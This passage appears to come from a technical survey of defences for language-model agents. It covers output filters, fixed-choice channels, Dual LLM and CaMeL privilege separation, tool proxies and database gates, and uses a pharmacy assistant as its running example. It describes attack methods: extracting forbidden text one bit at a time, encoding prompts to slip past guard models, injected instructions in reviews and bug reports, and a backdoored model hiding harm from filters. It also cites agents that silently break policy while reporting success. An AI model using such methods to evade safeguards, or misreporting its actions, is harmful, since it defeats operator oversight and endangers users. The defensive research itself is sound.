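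A user can extract a forbidden text even if the filter permits only two different replies. The user tells the model to use one reply for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for the text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 replies. The attack works only if the model follows these instructions and nobody notices 8,000 odd requests. An operator can make it harder by limiting the number of requests per account.

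Mosaic attacks are also limited because the user has to know how the pieces fit together. Single letters reveal nothing to a user who doesn't already know what to spell. The attacks are most dangerous when the pieces are hard to find and easy to assemble, as with the address. In that case, the pharmacy can forbid each piece separately or, better, keep other customers' addresses out of the model's input.

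### Harm that takes too long to find

Even where an exact check exists, it may take too long to run. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies this using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

The best-known puzzle asks for the value of

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

which means starting with *r*, squaring it *t* times, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. Take *r* = 2, *n* = 33 and *t* = 10. Squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The exponent, $2^{10}$ or 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so the answer is $2^4$, or 16. With large enough primes, cryptographers believe that nobody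 can find the shortcut from *n* alone in a reasonable time.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any model whose replies vary enough, there is a second model whose replies are harmful by some measure, but which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's. This is true even of filters that run for longer than the model. The second model hides a puzzle in the random draws that select its tokens, so its text looks ordinary and a filter that blocks gibberish doesn't catch it.

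The 2025 preprint *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* gives the formal version, under assumptions very different from those in the pharmacy example. Ball and colleagues design the second model and the measure of harm for the proof. The measure solves the hidden puzzle and uses the solution to rate the reply, which could take far longer than any filter can run. Neither the filter nor the model can use this measure. The theorem shows that some models would defeat every efficient filter, but it leaves open whether any commercial model is one of them.

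Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to determine. A pharmacist with the customer's record can see in seconds that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, so this theorem doesn't rule out a filter for that mistake. It is more relevant to harms that emerge slowly, such as their example of a business plan that quietly steers a company away from certain clients. The theorem also requires replies with enough randomness to hide a puzzle. The pharmacy's free text might have enough, but a choice among three labels carries at most 1.6 bits.

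Their result about filters on requests fits current practice better. It assumes only that the filter runs much faster than the model, and operators usually choose guard models far smaller than the models they protect. In a test with 1,097 attack prompts, Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them as written and between 66% and 88% when they were disguised with simple codes. The main model could then decode and answer prompts that the smaller guard had failed to recognise. But these codes are very different from time-lock puzzles, and an operator could decode the common ones before filtering.

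### Filters that must send one of the model's drafts

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) consider a filter that can query the model at most *q* times per prompt and must then choose one of the model's drafts. They assume that safety training makes harmful replies rarer but none impossible, and argue that the rate of harmful replies then stays above some minimum for each *q*.

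If each of *q* drafts is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all of them are harmful with probability $p^q$. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 4, that is 0.8%, and in those cases even a perfect judge would have no safe draft to choose. Dutt and colleagues also argue for stronger limits, but they only sketch the proofs.

The tests used prompts designed to draw out harmful replies from several models. The filter in this table used keywords to score each draft's risk and picked the draft with the lowest score.

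| Model | 1 draft | 16 drafts | 64 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% harmful | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | 24% harmful | 12% | 9% |

The formula can't explain floors this high. If each draft from the Llama model had independently had a 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 would have been harmful for about one prompt in a million. Some prompts probably produce harmful drafts nearly every time, much as some prompts kept failing in the retry experiments. Selection by keyword score may also have picked harmful drafts when safe ones were available. Dutt and colleagues also used keywords to label the final replies, so some of the replies still counted as harmful may be mislabelled.

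The minimum harmful rate no longer applies if the filter can send a fixed fallback. Always sending the fallback would reduce the rate of harmful outputs to zero, but the filter would then be useless. The pharmacy's layer can send a fallback, so the minimum doesn't apply to it, but its filter still has to detect when one is needed.

### Deciding a rule and making it true

A filter and a template can both be written as functions of the model's reply *r*:

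$$\text{filter}(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } r \text{ is permitted} \\ \text{fallback} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \text{template}(r) = p + r + s$$

The filter must check whether *r* is permitted before it can act, so a rule that is hard to check is hard for the filter to enforce. The template adds the notice *s* whatever the model wrote, so it satisfies the rule "every reply ends with the notice" without checking anything.

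The same method works for several other rules about form. Cutting every answer after 150 words enforces the length limit without first checking which answers are too long. Escaping every angle bracket ensures that no answer can open a comment, so the code doesn't have to detect comments.

Inserting text works only when a rule requires something to be present. It can't enforce a rule that forbids something, because the forbidden words would stay in the reply. Code can find and delete a banned phrase exactly, but to delete only the false sentences, it would have to know which ones are false. It could avoid that decision by deleting every answer, but then a customer who takes warfarin and asks about ibuprofen would learn nothing.

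## Limiting an untrusted model to fixed choices

The operator can let the model choose among a few fixed values, as with the urgency label, instead of deleting every answer. If the model is untrusted, an attacker may control that choice, but the list of values still limits what the attacker can convey.

### How much information a slot can carry

Information theory measures choices in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a slot with *k* permitted values carries at most

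$$\log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, an answer of 200 tokens can carry over 2,000 times as much as the urgency label.

| What the model controls | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One urgency label | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| One of the pharmacist's 61 prewritten replies | 61 | 5.9 bits |
| A label and a prewritten reply | 183 | 7.5 bits |
| Ten labels in a row | 59,049 | 15.8 bits |
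| 200 tokens of free text | $10^{1000}$ | about 3,300 bits |

Combining slots multiplies their possible values and adds their bits, so many narrow fields, long lists or repeated replies can together carry a lot of information. Numbers also need limits, because an integer of up to 1,000 digits has $10^{1000}$ possible values, as many as the free text.

A refusal also conveys information, so Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, counts it as one more value when calculating how much a restricted interface can carry. If the pharmacy's customers can tell the fallback from an ordinary reply, the label has four possible outcomes and can carry 2 bits. Displaying the layer's own copy of the label, as recommended earlier, also prevents the model from sending information through capitalization, which could otherwise add one bit for each of the 14 letters in "see a pharmacist".

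Fixed choices also limit how much the model can leak. Suppose a customer's record contains one of 1,000 equally likely conditions, and a manipulated model uses the label to hint at which. Someone who sees the label can make one best guess for each of its three possible values, so the chance of guessing correctly rises from 1 in 1,000 to at most 3 in 1,000. Smith argues in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that a theory of leakage must provide security guarantees of this kind to be useful.

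The calculation covers only the slot itself. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that passes a text, cuts it to its first two sentences or blocks it. The paper proves that this decision carries at most $\log_2 3$ bits. But the next model receives the whole of any text the filter passes, and attacks reworded to avoid the filter's phrase list still succeeded in 57% to 67% of runs.

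### Passing text along unread

A model's choices matter more when it has tools that let it act, for instance by sending email or ordering medicines. Developers call such a model an agent. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, moves data between them.

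If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model outputs a request to summarize `$VAR1`, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to display `$VAR2`. It receives only the variables' names, not their contents, so no instruction hidden in the email can reach it.

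The user does read the summary, though, and it could include instructions to go to an attacker's website and paste in scrambled text that contains their private data. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated and one mistake in the code could let untrusted text through.

An unread variable can also contain the wrong value. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model looks up Bob's address in meeting notes, hidden text in the notes could make it return an attacker's address. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, addresses this flaw in Willison's pattern. It turns the user's request into a short program and checks at each step that data goes only where it is allowed.

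The pattern is also too strict for many tasks. A model can't fix a bug if it isn't allowed to learn anything from the bug report. Willison made one exception for answers from a fixed set of categories that code can verify. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) developed the idea by ranking types of data by how much information they can carry. It suggests, for example, that a policy might let a true-or-false answer drawn from untrusted text influence an important action, because the text then contributes only one bit.

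### Type-directed privilege separation

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built whole agents around this exception. Their quarantined model may pass on four types of data: integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part), true-or-false values, and items from a list the designer has vetted. It can combine several of these in one message to the privileged model, which acts on the message and never sees the untrusted text.

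They tested the design on three tasks, each of which requires the agent to take untrusted text into account.

In the shopping task, the agent had to find and buy a product that matched one of 500 instructions. The product reviews were the untrusted text. The quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supported the product, and the privileged model received the median of each score. For the attack, the researchers added a fake safety alert to one review, claiming that the product was a banned substance and telling the agent to leave the page.

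In the calendar task, an agent arranged a meeting by email for each of 100 pairs of simulated people. The quarantined model turned the other person's emails into a list of times, chosen from one-hour slots in a single week. The attacker wrote back asking for the user's whole calendar.

The third task used 180 real bug reports from open-source software. The quarantined model chose one of 52 bug categories and one of three sizes for the repair, then listed suspicious passages of code by file number and line number. A planning model wrote three repair plans from that list. A judge that had read the bug report picked a plan but could return only its number, and the privileged model then made the repair. The attack was a sentence in the bug report asking the agent to create an unrelated file.

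| Task and model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | None | 21.8% | 31.7% |
| | Fixed types | 22.4% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | None | 90.0% | 63.0% |
| | Fixed types | 91.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | None | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| | Fixed types | 45.0% | 0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce performance in the first two tasks, where a few numbers or times contain most of what the agent needs. In bug fixing, it reduced performance by 23 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of the report's wording, which is important but is not captured by the categories and line numbers. The design also required considerable testing on a separate set of bugs.

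Each experiment used one fixed attack, so the zeros alone are weak evidence that the defense would hold against an attacker who tries many. The design is stronger evidence, because no sentence written by an attacker ever reaches the model that acts.

That argument assumes the privileged model won't decode numbers into sentences. In a repository with 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines each, a list of ten suspicious passages could carry about 350 bits, enough for about 44 characters of text. A model that receives a list of line numbers has no obvious reason to read it as a coded message, but Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent such attacks.

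The design also assumes that the privileged model is trustworthy. If the operator unknowingly used the same backdoored model in both roles, the quarantined copy could trigger the privileged copy's backdoor with a single prearranged number, and limiting output types wouldn't prevent this.

### False values of the right type

An attacker who can't pass instructions through the fixed choices may still be able to pass false information. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model, and acknowledge that an attacker could get the quarantined model to pass on irrelevant information. The number of bits in an output limits how much an attacker can communicate, but has little to do with how much harm one wrong value can do. In the pharmacy example, a manipulated model can label an emergency "self-care", which carries only 1.58 bits but can lead someone having a heart attack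 to stay home.

In the shopping task, the median provides some protection. If four honest reviews score 7, 8, 8 and 9, no fifth score can move the median from 8, although a 0 would pull the average down to 6.4. Four false zeros would lower the median to 3.5. An attacker who can post enough reviews can still turn the agent away from a good product, even if no instruction in them reaches the agent.

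Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, studied false values more systematically. Their system hides reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a web page from the agent. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a hidden part but must specify the type of answer. It can ask at most five questions about each part, a list of possible answers can have at most ten options, and a numeric answer needs a minimum and a maximum. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent, 8% against one whose instructions warned of attacks, and never against the agent with masking.

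They then assumed that the attacker could make the quarantined model return any permitted value, and had another model look for ways to exploit this. Most of the attacks it found would only waste the agent's time, but two threatened security. In one, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it asks the quarantined model "Is this project name dotfiles?" about each one in turn until it gets a yes. If the model falsely answers yes for the attacker's project, the agent invites the colleague to that project instead. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the projects at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

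The pharmacy can examine its label in the same way, by assuming that an attacker picks it and asking what the worst choice would do. The answer is "self-care" for a heart attack, and there are several ways to make that less likely or less harmful:

- A separate model call can choose the label from the customer's question alone. A doctored leaflet then can't influence the label, although a backdoor in the model still could.
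- Code can set a minimum. If the question contains "chest pain", the code changes any lower label to "emergency". The model can then raise the urgency but not lower it. This works only for listed phrases, so it would miss "it feels like someone is sitting on me".
- The pharmacy can drop "self-care" from the list. The worst label for an emergency is then "see a pharmacist", and the cost is that people with minor complaints make unnecessary trips to the counter.

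### Allowing short hints

Some tasks need more than numbers and lists. Nikolić and colleagues found four kinds of GitLab task that their agent couldn't complete without free text, such as naming a project's top contributor. Their system can return this text if the user approves it first. This works only if users read what they approve, and Willison expects them to get tired and click "OK" to everything.

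*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets short free text through. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted material, and a Safe Agent, which sees none of it, takes the actions. The Explore Agent also follows what the Safe Agent has done so far and, before each step, can send it a hint about what it needs next, usually limited to 100 characters. A detector blocks hints that look like attacks, and the Safe Agent is instructed not to treat hints as commands.

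| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 232 software bugs, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two models, nothing passed on | 0% | 0% |
| | Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tasks), Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Hints of up to 200 characters | 62.9% | 0.1% |

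The hints preserved the agent's ability to fix bugs, which Jacob and colleagues' fixed types had not. (CaMeL's score is a little low because Hu and colleagues allowed it fewer retries than usual to save computation. The original paper reported about 35%.)

The hints, however, come without a guarantee. A 100-character hint using 95 printable characters can carry about 657 bits, which is not much more than ten suspicious passages of code can carry. But the hint is in plain language, so the Safe Agent can follow it without decoding anything, and 100 characters is more than enough for a command to delete a file. The design relies on the observation that short attacks rarely work on the latest models.

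Hu and colleagues tested this with an attack designed for their system. They used another model to search for persuasive hints, then added text to each bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of them. When tested separately, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time. In full runs, at least one malicious hint got past the detector for 57 of the 232 bugs, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all the bugs. The attack never succeeded when the researchers repeated those 11 runs five times each, so its earlier successes seem to have been partly random, but an attacker who can file many bug reports needs only one to work.

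The experiments also varied the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters, and removed it altogether. Longer hints helped the Safe Agent fix more bugs but also let more attacks succeed. The samples were small, with usefulness tested on 20 bugs and attacks on ten searches at a time, so the results show the direction of the trade-off better than its exact shape. An operator has to choose a limit without knowing how a better attacker would change the trade-off. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, the system cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent.

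### Hiding tools from the model

An operator can also limit which actions a model may choose. A proxy that checks every action before it happens can enforce some rules exactly (see the previous section). The simplest such rule is a list of permitted tools.

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) built a proxy for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to find and call tools. Each agent has a signed token that specifies its role. When an agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only the tools that the agent's role permits. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks permission again, in case the model has made up the tool's name or found it in an injected instruction. The proxy's own processing took a median of 1.5 milliseconds.

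Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a forbidden tool. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Three small models tried every task under three conditions: with no restriction, with instructions that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, and with the proxy. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

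| Model | No restriction | Instructions only | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The first two columns probably overstate the problem, because the test forced the models to choose a tool, so they couldn't refuse. Larger models may also follow such instructions more reliably. The proxy's figure would still be zero if models could refuse or were larger, because the proxy never passes on a call to a forbidden tool.

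The model still chooses among the tools it can see. Uppala also gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, and this time let them decline to call a tool. With the proxy in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly called no tool for 99% of them, but Llama did so for only 29%. For the rest, it called a permitted tool that couldn't do the job. The model also fills in the details of each call, so an agent that may issue refunds can still refund the wrong person. An attacker who could forge a token or rewrite a tool's description could also get around the proxy.

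### Checking each action against the records

Code can also examine the details of a call. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline whose tools carry out any correctly written command, even one that company policy forbids. An agent could cancel a non-refundable booking and report success without triggering an error. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

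The researchers added four gates, short programs that compare each proposed change with the airline's database and either allow it or reject it with a reason. The gates raised the share of tasks completed from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs on the same tasks gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat that test.

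These gates made the agent more useful as well as safer, because a forbidden change usually ruined the task. In one task, the customer lies about a booking to get it cancelled. The agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The lie had no effect on the gate because it reads only the database.

A gate always applies its rule as written, but programmers can write the rule badly. The researchers compared each gate's blocked changes with the correct solutions.

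| Gate | Changes blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations must meet the fare rules | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage changes must match the allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| The number of passengers can't change | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation gate produced most of the improvement. The baggage gate was nearly always wrong, so an operator should test each gate separately before relying on it.

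After a gate rejects a change, the model has to find another way to complete the task. In one task it kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs. The gates also fail open, so a gate that crashes lets the change through. A pharmacy would want a crashed gate to block the change instead.

At the pharmacy, a gate could check that each order matches a valid prescription and doesn't exceed the prescribed quantity. Even a manipulated model then couldn't order a medicine that nobody had prescribed. But if a customer with valid prescriptions for both warfarin and a painkiller asks for the painkiller, the model could still order the warfarin.
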